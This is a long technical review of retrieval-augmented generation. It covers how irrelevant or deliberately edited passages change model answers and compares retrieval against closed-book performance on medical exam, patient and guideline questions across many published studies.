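Retrieval often returns irrelevant text, and longer prompts usually include more of it. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, found that this text makes answers worse. It can also interfere with the model's recall of facts. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, cites a 2024 study in which six models abandoned answers from memory in more than 60% of cases when the prompt contained other text, even when it was irrelevant.

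The instructions can cause part of the problem. *In RAG We Trust?* required the model to answer only from the documents whenever it received any. The wrong answers in the last column were calculated by subtracting right answers and abstentions from the total.

| Documents | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| True but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% | 0% |

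The model scored zero with the irrelevant passages because it followed its instructions, not because it was confused. Ordinary retrieval reduced right and wrong answers by the same amount, so it would tie with closed-book answering on a measure like the Omniscience Index.

This small experiment used one model, Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to run on a machine with 8 GB of memory. The 147 runs in each row cover only 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous people and places. Such questions favour closed-book recall, and questions about a hospital's private protocols would probably give the opposite result.

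Another way to limit distraction is to keep the documents out of the prompt. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied systems that convert each document into a small set of extra weights and add them to the model when the document is retrieved. This made models less sensitive to irrelevant documents, but it lost fine detail and did not consistently beat ordinary retrieval. Using both methods together worked best.

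### When the passage contradicts memory

Older studies found different results when a document contradicted a model's own recall. Models kept their own answer about 47% of the time in one study, but followed the document about 96% of the time in another. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the false text. The first study replaced a name in an existing passage, leaving details that still fitted the original name. The second used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

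Jeripity Venkata then tested newer models on 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film. Each prompt contained one false sentence followed by the question, with no instruction about what to trust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 98% of the time. When each model had first given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85% and 84%. When models were instructed to use their own knowledge, the rate ranged from 6% to 71% across five models.

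These rates include questions that the models could not have answered anyway, so they don't measure how often a false sentence overrode a correct answer. But even when the questions were limited to the most popular third of subjects, four of the five models followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time. Popularity mattered more after a model had committed to an answer. Llama 4 Maverick then followed 85% of false sentences about the least popular subjects and 54% of those about the most popular.

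How confidently a passage states its claim also affects whether a model follows it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave small open models the same false claims either as confident statements, such as "The grass is definitely purple", or as unverified rumours. Qwen2.5 7B followed about 90% of the confident statements and 14% of the rumours.

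The researchers found a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponded to this difference. Swapping the values along that direction between confident and doubtful prompts reproduced 30–68% of the change in behaviour, depending on the model. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the direction that worked for questions about colours had little effect on questions about materials.

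An outdated guideline has the same authoritative tone as a current one. If larger models respond to tone in a similar way, they will probably rely on a document whose only fault is its age.

### One edited statement, two instructions

Zhou and colleagues tested how often a false passage replaces an answer that a model can already give. Their benchmark, RAG-Stress, works as follows:

1. The model answers each question closed-book. Let *K* be the set of questions it gets right.
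2. The researchers take a passage that supports the right answer and edit one statement so that it supports a chosen wrong answer of the same type. They leave the other documents unchanged.
3. The model answers again with the edited passage, under one of two instructions. The strict instruction makes the documents the main source of truth, even if they seem mistaken. The soft one tells the model to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts.

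The main measure is the misleading rate:

misleading rate = (number of questions in *K* answered with the planted answer and not the right one) / (number of questions in *K*)

In one example, a small model answered "Tomb Raider" closed-book. After the researchers changed the passage to support "Uncharted", the model kept its answer under the soft instruction but switched under the strict one.

The fifteen systems fall into three groups. Seven are large models accessed through an API, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Four are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The other four are search agents trained by reinforcement learning to find and use documents. Zhou and colleagues turned off live search and gave every system documents they had prepared. The table gives average misleading rates for each group.

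| Questions | API, strict | API, soft | Small open, strict | Small open, soft | Search agents, strict | Search agents, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general trivia | 22% | 10% | 37% | 25% | 48% | 38% |
| HotpotQA, several facts combined | 26% | 12% | 43% | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| Medical exam, English | 24% | 11% | 40% | 23% | 50% | 40% |
| Medical exam, Chinese | 23% | 11% | 45% | 27% | 51% | 42% |

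The strict instruction raised the misleading rate by 10.9 to 13.5 points on average across the three general question sets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and SearchQA). An increase is unsurprising, because the model was told to follow the documents. But the instruction brought little benefit when the documents were correct. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, average accuracy with unedited documents differed by at most one point between the two instructions in every group.

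Search agents were the easiest to mislead, even under the soft instruction. Training a model to rely on search results might cause this, but the agents differ from the other systems in other ways too. *K* also differs between systems. A model that knows only the easiest answers may be less likely to abandon them than it would be to abandon harder ones, so comparisons between groups are less reliable than comparisons between instructions.

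The API models' rates are far below the 98–99% that Jeripity Venkata found for a lone false sentence. Zhou and colleagues used only questions the model could answer, supplied whole passages and changed just one statement. As in the older study that replaced names, the rest of the passage may have contained details that made the false answer less plausible. A real document that is wrong throughout could therefore mislead models more often than these passages did.

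### Position and medical questions

Models adopted the false answer most often when it appeared near the end of the passage. On TriviaQA with the strict instruction, the average misleading rate was 37.0% at the end, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. The order was the same on the other two general sets and under both instructions, although not for every model.

A closer check on 300 questions supports only part of this pattern. Under the strict instruction, both models in the check had rates about ten points higher at the end than in the middle. The differences between beginning and middle could easily be due to chance, as could all the differences under the soft instruction.

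The medical test used 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese exam questions, with one of the incorrect options as the planted answer. GPT-5.6 answered 912 of the English questions correctly closed-book. It then gave the planted answer to 21.4% of these (about 195) under the strict instruction, and to 9.8% (about 89) under the soft instruction, which let it use its own knowledge. Strong medical knowledge therefore gave only partial protection against planted answers.

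Among the small open models, those developed mainly for English were easier to mislead in Chinese, where they also recalled fewer answers. Mistral 7B's strict rate was 44% in English and 52% in Chinese, while Qwen3 8B's was higher in English. The two exams contain different questions, so this doesn't prove that weaker language skills were the cause.

People checked 1,000 of the edited passages, and 88% met all the criteria, such as supporting the false answer and reading fluently. Restricting the comparison to these passages slightly increased the gap between instructions. Rewording the instructions changed the gap by less than two points.

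### Does trusting documents also correct more errors?

The strict instruction might be worth using despite its higher misleading rate if it also made models correct more of their own errors. Zhou and colleagues examined this in a separate audit of 500 trivia questions, using compressed versions of two small models. They measured how often edited passages overrode the models' answers and how often clean passages corrected the models' errors.

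| Model | Override rate, soft | Override rate, strict | Correction rate, soft | Correction rate, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.5% | 64.5% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.2% | 63.8% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

The strict instruction clearly increased overrides. The small differences in correction could be due to chance, and the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about two. Correction probably differed little because a model with no firm answer of its own uses the document under either instruction.

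Override rates were higher in the audit than in the main test, possibly because the other passages in the audit came from unrelated questions and contained neither answer, so nothing else in the prompt supported the right one.

Both the audit and the main test count only answers that match the planted falsehood. The misleading rate therefore excludes harmful overrides in which the model declines or gives a different wrong answer, so it is a lower bound on the rate of harmful overrides with these edited passages.

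*In RAG We Trust?* tested the effect of making one of three passages false, using automatic edits that changed names or numbers or inserted a "not". The model failed on 36% of the questions it had answered correctly with clean passages, in many cases by declining to answer. It repeated a false detail in only 11% of all runs.

Most real searches don't return a deliberately altered passage. If 2% did, and those passages misled a model 22% of the time, it would lose only about 0.4% of the answers it knew. Ordinary passages can do more damage. In Buskila's medical comparison, small models lost 22–25% of their correct answers even though no passages had been deliberately altered.

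### When strict instructions make sense

Some questions are about what a particular document contains. An employee who asks how much leave a company policy allows wants the policy's figure, even if most companies offer a different one. A nurse who asks about a hospital's protocol needs the hospital's dose. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) point out in *When Context Misleads* that a system that always discounts its documents fails these users, but always relying on them fails people who want to know whether a claim is true. *Task Matters* (2025) supports this distinction with experiments in which the same passage helped or harmed performance depending on whether the task called for the document or for memory.

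Strict instructions also make sense when the facts have changed. Rashtchian and Juan mention a question about how many food allergens US labels must list. The answer has been nine since 2023, when sesame joined the list, but a model trained mostly on older text may recall eight. The old ceftriaxone dose is a more dangerous example. Ten years of guidance made 250 mg well known, so a model instructed to prefer well-known facts could reject the current CDC page.

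A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose the document and the model's memory disagree and one of them is right. Let *q* be the share of these conflicts in which the document is right, and suppose the strict instruction makes the model follow the document in an additional share *d*. Accuracy on these conflicts then changes by

*dq* − *d*(1 − *q*) = *d*(2*q* − 1)

When *d* is 0.12, roughly the gap in RAG-Stress, the strict instruction adds about 11 points if the document is right 95% of the time and subtracts about 5 points if the document is right only 30% of the time. A maintained collection of current guidelines should be close to the first case, while open web pages that contradict a well-known fact may be closer to the second.

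The calculation assumes that the instruction has the same effect whether the document is right or wrong. The audit suggests otherwise, since the strict instruction increased overrides without a clear rise in corrections. But the audit used trivia questions, and a model that doesn't know the answer is likely to follow the document anyway. A model that confidently recalls an outdated dose may be less likely to follow it, and the strict instruction could help in that case. RAG-Stress does not test this case separately, so the argument for strict instructions when facts have changed rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

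Jin and colleagues adjust how much the model trusts the documents according to what the user wants. Their method computes the probability of each possible next piece of text three times: with the user's full prompt, with an instruction to follow the document, and without the document. It then combines them:

*p*(final) ∝ *p*(user) × (*p*(document) / *p*(memory))^*λ*

A positive *λ* moves the answer towards the document and a negative one towards memory. The method chooses *λ* based on the user's instruction, how strongly the two sources disagree and how confident the model is in each. In some cases where the model is much more confident in its memory, the method skips this step and uses the answer from memory.

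Suppose an old guideline gives 250 mg but the model remembers 500 mg. These invented probabilities show the effect of the formula:

| | 250 mg | 500 mg |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 60% | 40% |
| Following the document | 90% | 10% |
| Memory alone | 20% | 80% |
| Combined, *λ* = 0.5 | 90% | 10% |
| Combined, *λ* = −0.5 | 20% | 80% |

On tests with false documents, the method raised accuracy by up to 65 points over ordinary RAG when users asked for the true answer. It also preserved or improved the model's ability to follow a document on request. But the formula doesn't account for which source is newer. If the document gave the current 500 mg dose and the model recalled 250 mg, a negative *λ* would push the answer towards the outdated 250 mg.

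## Comparisons on medical examination and patient questions

Retrieval has usually changed a model's accuracy on medical exam questions by only a few points, and has often lowered it. It has helped much more on questions about published research, where a search can often find the paper the question is about. Medical experts who checked longer answers to patients' questions and exam cases found slightly more errors and omissions in those written with retrieved passages.

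In a cardiology study from March 2026, retrieval raised the scores of all 14 models tested. The study used documents that closely matched the exam, and the models rewrote each question before searching.

### The 18% gain of 2024

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic comparison in the field. Its benchmark, MIRAGE, combines 7,663 questions from five existing sets. MMLU-Med, MedQA and MedMCQA contain four-option exam questions. PubMedQA and BioASQ contain yes-or-no questions about research, and PubMedQA also allows "maybe". PubMedQA normally supplies the relevant abstract with each question, but MIRAGE leaves it out so that the system has to find it.

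The retriever searched PubMed abstracts, textbooks, Wikipedia and StatPearls, a collection of articles for clinicians. Its query was the question without the answer options, and the prompt included 32 retrieved passages.

The reported gain of up to 18%, which other papers often repeat, is for GPT-3.5. With retrieval, its average score rose from 60.7% to 71.6%, an increase of 11 percentage points, or 18% of the starting score. The relative gains of the other five models ranged from 1% to 13%.

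| Question set | Questions | GPT-3.5 closed-book | GPT-3.5 with retrieval | GPT-4 closed-book | GPT-4 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med (exam) | 1,089 | 72.9% | 75.5% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| MedQA (exam) | 1,273 | 65.0% | 66.6% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| MedMCQA (exam) | 4,183 | 55.3% | 58.0% | 69.9% | 66.7% |
| PubMedQA (research) | 500 | 36.0% | 67.4% | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| BioASQ (research) | 618 | 74.3% | 90.3% | 84.3% | 92.6% |
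| Average of the five sets | | 60.7% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 80.0% |

Almost 90% of GPT-3.5's gain from retrieval came from the two research sets. GPT-4 scored lower with retrieval than without it on all three exam sets. The average gives each set equal weight, although the research sets contain only 15% of the questions. If every question counted equally, the gain would be 5.5 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.4 points for GPT-4.

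The research questions in PubMedQA suit retrieval because PubMed contains the papers they are based on. The search ranked the right abstract first for about 80% of these questions. One passage was enough for GPT-3.5 to benefit, and adding more lowered its accuracy. On exam questions, it needed many passages to benefit, and with eight or fewer it could do worse than it did without retrieval.

Retrieving from the wrong collection could also reduce accuracy substantially. When GPT-3.5 received passages only from StatPearls or only from textbooks, its accuracy on BioASQ fell from 74% to around 60%.

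Later tests found much the same pattern. In *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026), retrieval changed the scores of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by −0.6, +2.8 and −0.4 points on the three exam sets but raised its PubMedQA score from 57% to 78%. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025) reports no consistent gain from retrieval on healthcare exam questions in English or Spanish. In that test, the relevance of the retrieved passages was almost unrelated to whether the model answered correctly.

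### Eighteen experts check each stage

Multiple-choice scores don't separate search errors from reading errors, so Kim and colleagues asked 18 medical experts to check each stage.

The researchers used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online consultation platform and 100 case descriptions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered every question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers. To test a typical system, the researchers reviewed 29 papers on medical RAG and chose the most common retriever, MedCPT, along with widely used collections such as PubMed and medical textbooks. Each retrieval prompt included 16 passages.

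The experts made 80,502 judgements. Pairs of experts judged some of the same items, and the table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| What the experts judged | Judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage supports a statement that the answer must include | 30,800 | 0.76 |
| Which passages a model's reference came from | 26,032 | 0.93 |
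| Whether a statement in an answer is true | 15,970 | 0.51 |
| Whether an answer includes a required statement | 7,700 | 0.74 |

The largest loss occurred at the search step. Overall, 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, with 28% for patients' questions and only 15% for exam cases. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages was relevant. Together, the passages supported 33% of the statements the answers needed to include.

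The models then chose poorly among these passages. On average, GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones. Of the retrieved passages it cited, 41% were relevant (precision), and it cited 49% of the relevant passages (recall). Llama's precision was 43% and its recall about 27%. Citing passages at random would have given a precision of about 22%, so the models had some ability to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, since a model can draw on a passage without citing it.

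Some references were neither retrieved nor real. About 38% of Llama's references were not to retrieved passages, and the researchers could not find 77% of these online. Such references were far less common with GPT-4o.

The final answers were slightly worse with retrieval on every measure.

| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
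| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every required statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Required statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

GPT-4o's score fell from 68% to 62%, a net loss of 12 answers out of 200. Answers contained about 20 statements on average, and a single false statement made an answer fail. Because the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were true, a few disputed judgements could have changed this result noticeably. The comparison is more reliable than the agreement figure suggests, since the same expert judged all four answers to a question. Even so, the results are stronger evidence that ordinary retrieval failed to help than that it did much harm.

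### What retrieval added and what it displaced

Kim and colleagues also grouped the required statements by whether a retrieved passage supported them and whether the model cited that passage. The table shows the share of each group that the answers included.

| Did a passage support the statement? | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama without retrieval | Llama with retrieval |
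|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and the model cited it | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Yes, but the model did not cite it | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| No | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

Retrieval helped when the search found supporting evidence and the model cited it. These cases probably overstate the benefit of retrieval slightly, because a model is more likely to cite a source for a statement if it includes that statement in its answer.

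When the passages didn't cover a required statement, Llama left out information that it had often included without the passages. It may have treated them as a guide to what the answer should discuss. The passages didn't cover about two-thirds of the required statements, so the losses on these easily outweighed the gains on the rest.

Irrelevant passages also made Llama's answers less accurate. Its statements were true 93.8% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Questions with relevant passages may have been easier, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gap was much larger for Llama.

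In one example, GPT-4o correctly judged a blood prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal when answering closed-book. With retrieval, it called the same level abnormal because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL, which did not apply to the case.

### Filtering passages and rewriting the question

Kim and colleagues then tried two changes to the system:

1. Before searching, the model answers the question closed-book, and the retriever uses this answer as its query. An answer about a suspected disease may match a textbook better than a long description of a patient.
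2. A second model removes passages it considers irrelevant. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B for this task on the experts' judgements. After training, 59% of the passages it kept were relevant, and it kept 66% of all the relevant ones. GPT-4o without such training kept only 32% of the relevant passages.

Rewriting raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32% on MedQA, although the filtering model, not the experts, estimated these shares. The method also relies on the model's memory, so if the first answer names the wrong disease, the search may return passages about that disease.

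The researchers tested the changes on five sets of exam questions, with 1 to 32 passages in the prompt. The table shows each system's best result with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Question set | Closed-book | Ordinary retrieval | Rewriting and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
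| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

The largest gain over closed-book answering was 12 points, on MedMCQA, but ordinary retrieval with 32 passages already gained nine points there. MedQA is better evidence that the changes to retrieval helped, since ordinary retrieval never matched the closed-book score on that dataset. The scores in both retrieval columns are somewhat inflated because each is the best of six settings.

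GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It gained nothing on the other three sets, where its closed-book accuracy was already between 86% and 93%.

Replacing MedCPT with BM25 or a newer embedding model did not consistently improve results. Query wording and the removal of bad passages mattered more than the choice of retriever.

### Questions from patients

Patients' questions are usually short, so they contain fewer distracting details than exam cases, but their everyday wording can be ambiguous. When a patient asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, the retriever in Kim and colleagues' system returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character. Another patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Without retrieval, both models correctly discussed how long a person stays ill, but with retrieval they discussed the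 length of the flu season.

With retrieval, GPT-4o made a less obvious error when asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time. It answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies had used that dose. Those studies were about other matters, and a commonly tested dose isn't necessarily the safest.

In *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?*, Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues (2025) also found that retrieval made answers worse. They tested four open models on questions from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases. Closed-book answers consistently scored higher on both automatic measures and qualitative assessments, though retrieval did about as well in a few areas, such as agreement with scientific consensus. Only 15% of the top five retrieved passages were relevant.

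*Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation* reports an earlier test on 100 eye-care questions, in which retrieval made answers less accurate but better supported by evidence, and so easier to check. Healthcare professionals scored the answers on a five-point scale. With retrieval, the average score for accuracy fell from 3.52 to 3.23, while the average for supporting evidence rose from 1.86 to 2.48. Completeness fell from 3.47 to 3.27, a difference that could be due to chance.

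Retrieval sometimes lowers scores because the collection doesn't contain the answer. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports slightly lower scores for Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma 27B when they had passages from HIV guidelines. The researchers then excluded questions for which a model's output stated that the guidelines lacked the necessary information. Among the remaining questions, retrieval improved Llama's answers to complex ones but still worsened its answers to simple ones.

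### Five open models and ten question sets

Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in June 2026. They tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of questions, using four retrievers and four collections. Each prompt with retrieval included five documents. They conclude that retrieval changed scores slightly and inconsistently, typically by no more than one or two points, and that the choice of model mattered far more.

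On the seven sets with free-text answers, the best collection raised a model's average score by at most 1.2 points out of 100. But the main score, ROUGE-L, measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order, which is a poor test of medical accuracy.

If the reference answer is "Give a single 500 mg injection of ceftriaxone," an answer that changes only the dose, to 250 mg, shares seven of the eight words and scores 88. "Ceftriaxone 500 mg IM once" gives the right treatment but scores 31, because only "500 mg" matches in order. The models in this comparison averaged about 14. A small change in such a score could accompany a large change in accuracy or reflect only different wording.

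The other three sets are multiple-choice exams, where accuracy is easy to measure. Retrieval did more harm there than the overall summary suggests.

| Model | Closed-book | With retrieval, worst to best collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 82.3–86.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6% | 84.0–84.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 79.7–81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 77.3–80.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 68.6–72.3% |

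Eighteen of the 20 combinations of model and collection scored below the closed-book result, 12 of them by more than two points. The largest drop on a single exam was Mistral's, from 72.6% to 61.3% on MedMCQA with PubMed abstracts.

The closed-book scores are surprisingly high, however. Llama 3.1 8B scored 81% on MedMCQA here, compared with 53% in Kim and colleagues' test and the 76% that Li and Zhu report for GPT-4o, a much stronger model. The studies' different samples and prompts are unlikely to explain the 28-point gap between the two Llama scores. If something in the set-up favoured closed-book answering, the true losses from retrieval would be smaller.

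Long prompts may also have prevented the small models from giving a usable answer. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues put ten worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 83% to 10%. Guessing would give 25% on four-option questions, so the model must often have failed to choose an option. Five retrieved documents could cause a milder form of the same problem, and some of the loss would then have little to do with medical content.

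### Is the search or the reading at fault?

Nourbakhsh and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is the models' limited ability to use evidence. One reason they give is that changing the collection made little difference, even when Yahoo Answers replaced PubMed. This would happen if the models didn't use their documents, but it would also happen if none of the collections contained the answers. They didn't measure how often the documents for the exam questions were relevant.

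They also ran a more direct test with 100 PubMedQA questions for which a language model had judged that all four retrievers found enough information to answer. They then added 20 unrelated documents to see how well the models could ignore them. The table gives the results with BM25.

| Model | Closed-book | Relevant documents | Relevant and unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
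| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The Qwen models gained nothing from relevant documents, which supports the argument. But when Li and Zhu gave Qwen2.5 72B ordinary search results for PubMedQA questions, its accuracy rose from 31% to 69%, so the model can use such abstracts well in a different set-up.

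The prompt may explain part of the difference between the Qwen results. Li and Zhu had the model reason in steps and then review its answer, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues asked only for an answer. When Li and Zhu made GPT-3.5 answer PubMedQA questions directly, its accuracy fell from 69% to 63%. This suggests the prompt matters, but a six-point effect is too small to explain the whole difference.

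Kim and colleagues measured search and selection on the same questions and found that search was the larger problem. The search found no support for 67% of the required statements. Coverage fell by nearly ten more points when the models chose which passages to cite.

The two studies' results differ mostly because they tested different kinds of questions. When a question is about a published paper, an ordinary search often finds the right abstract, and the remaining difficulty is interpreting it correctly. When a question describes a patient, the search usually fails to find a useful passage. Better reading would still help, because a model that could recognise a useless passage would lose less accuracy from receiving it.

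### Cardiology questions with matching documents

Retrieval worked much better in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 14 models on 449 multiple-choice questions from a programme that cardiologists use to prepare for their board exam. Each model rewrote the question as a search query and then received up to 15 passages from a collection of 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents, most of them the kind a candidate would study.

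All 14 models scored higher with retrieval, and nine of the gains were statistically significant. The table shows eight of the models. Its last column divides the gain by the share of questions the model got wrong closed-book, because a weaker model has more errors to correct.

| Model | Closed-book | With retrieval | Gain (points) | Gain ÷ closed-book errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% | 1.2 | 9% |
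| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% | 4.0 | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% | 9.4 | 40% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73.7% | 78.0% | 4.3 | 16% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 73.3% | 83.1% | 9.8 | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% | 23.6 | 46% |
| Cohere Command | 32.3% | 50.6% | 18.3 | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% | 32.6 | 43% |

The gains for DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 could be due to chance. Llama gained 33 points, but not all of this improvement came from medical information in the passages. The model tended to choose option A when it answered closed-book, and retrieval removed this bias.

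The closed-book prompt may also have lowered some models' scores. It asked for the letter of the answer first and the explanation afterwards, so an ordinary model could not work through the case before answering. DeepSeek R1 reasons before it answers, which may be one reason it did so well without retrieval. In the retrieval condition, every model first had to restate the question as a query, and this step may have helped in ways unrelated to the documents.

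The document collection still seems the most likely reason the results differ from those of other exam studies. Cardiology exams test professional societies' recommendations, which the documents contained. In Buskila's comparison, where retrieval brought no significant gain, the passages were explanations of other exam questions. Tarabanis and colleagues didn't test another collection or search without rewriting, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

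The questions were also behind a paywall, and a web search did not find them. The models had therefore probably not memorised the answers, whereas they may have memorised answers to public exam questions. Retrieval would then have more to add.

### Do stronger models gain less?

The weakest models gained the most from retrieval in the cardiology study, as the break-even formula predicts. *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance* reports a similar pattern in rheumatology, where small models benefited most consistently.

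Li and Zhu conclude the opposite, that larger models tend to benefit more. Their results show that both conclusions can be true. The table gives averages over the five MIRAGE question sets.

| Model | Closed-book | With retrieval | Gain (points) | Gain ÷ closed-book errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 48.4% | 52.5% | 4.1 | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.9% | 58.8% | 7.9 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 53.1% | 63.9% | 10.8 | 23% |
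| GPT-3.5 | 62.0% | 71.7% | 9.7 | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 80.2% | 85.2% | 5.0 | 25% |

PMC-LLaMA made the most errors without retrieval but gained the least from it, presumably because it was poor at using the passages. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each gained about a quarter of the points they had missed without retrieval. GPT-4o gained fewer points only because it had made about half as many errors as GPT-3.5. Retrieval therefore helped mid-range models most, because they could use the passages well but still made many errors without them.

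A single average cannot describe how retrieval affects every model. Sivakumar and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which retrieval multiplied the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, by 1.35. If that figure applied to every model's accuracy, a score of 60% would rise to 67%, and a score of 90% to 92%. But with retrieval, GPT-4 lost accuracy on all three of Xiong and colleagues' exam sets, and most of the open models in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' comparison also lost accuracy.

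The best models now have little room to improve on the older exams. According to *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, GPT-5, released in 2025, answered 95.6% of MedQA questions correctly without retrieval. If retrieved passages corrected half of its errors, its score would rise by only 2.2 points. That gain would disappear if the passages also changed 2.3% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Some of its high score may come from having seen exam questions in training, since MedQA has been public for years.

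Questions about medical evidence leave more room for improvement. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (Wang and Chen, 2026) tested GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 8,530 questions from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many studies. A language model wrote the questions, each with the answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence", and human reviewers approved 85% of those they checked.

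| Model | Closed-book | With PubMed abstracts | Gain (points) | Gain ÷ closed-book errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 75.2% | 7.4 | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 79.9% | 19.6 | 49% |

GPT-5, the stronger model, gained less from retrieval than GPT-4o-mini, as the formula predicts, but it also finished behind. Having fewer errors to correct can't explain that, because GPT-5 would have kept its lead if retrieval had corrected the same share of both models' wrong answers and made the same share of their right answers wrong. Retrieval must have corrected a smaller share of GPT-5's wrong answers, made a larger share of its right answers wrong, or both. Perhaps GPT-5 relied more on its own view of the evidence, while GPT-4o-mini followed the abstracts.

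Accuracy rose above 90% when the models received the abstract of the review each question was based on. Random abstracts lowered accuracy only slightly, unlike the unrelated documents in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' test. For GPT-5, finding the right review therefore seems to be a larger problem than being distracted by the wrong one.

The results also suggest that a strong model needs search most for questions drawn from rarely cited reviews. GPT-5 answered 79% of questions correctly closed-book when the source review was among the most cited, but only 59% when it was among the least cited. The age of the review made little difference, so a review's citation count probably reflects how often other texts repeat its findings.

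## Questions whose answer lies in a particular document

Some professional questions are answered in one particular document. A surgeon may need to know what the national guideline recommends, or a drug company may need to know what an official committee wrote about its medicine. Retrieval has brought some of its largest gains on such questions. It nearly tripled the share of questions about stroke guidelines that one small model answered correctly, and it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on rare medical cases from 56% to 82%.

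These tests also favour retrieval, because researchers usually write the questions from the documents that the system then searches. Real users word their questions differently and often ask about things the documents don't cover. At one university, the best search found the right page for 90% of the questions that software had generated from the documents, but for at most 55% of the students' own questions that the documents could answer.

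### A guideline on mouth cancer

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested models on 50 questions about the German guideline for oral cavity carcinoma, with reference answers taken from the guideline. Of these questions, 22 asked for facts, 17 asked for the strength of a recommendation or its evidence, and 11 asked for a clinical decision or described a patient.

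In the first round, six systems answered every question three times, and three specialists rated the 900 answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. A version of GPT-5 with the guideline uploaded scored 3.80. ConsensusGPT, which also uses GPT-5 but searches the scientific literature, scored 3.50. The four open models, which had no documents, scored between 2.54 and 2.86.

This comparison can't show how much the guideline helped, because the best system also had a different underlying model. Vollmer and colleagues therefore ran a paired test, in which five models each answered the questions with and without the guideline. The search combined BM25 with embeddings, reranked the results and put the best five passages in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 then scored each answer against the reference without being told which system wrote it.

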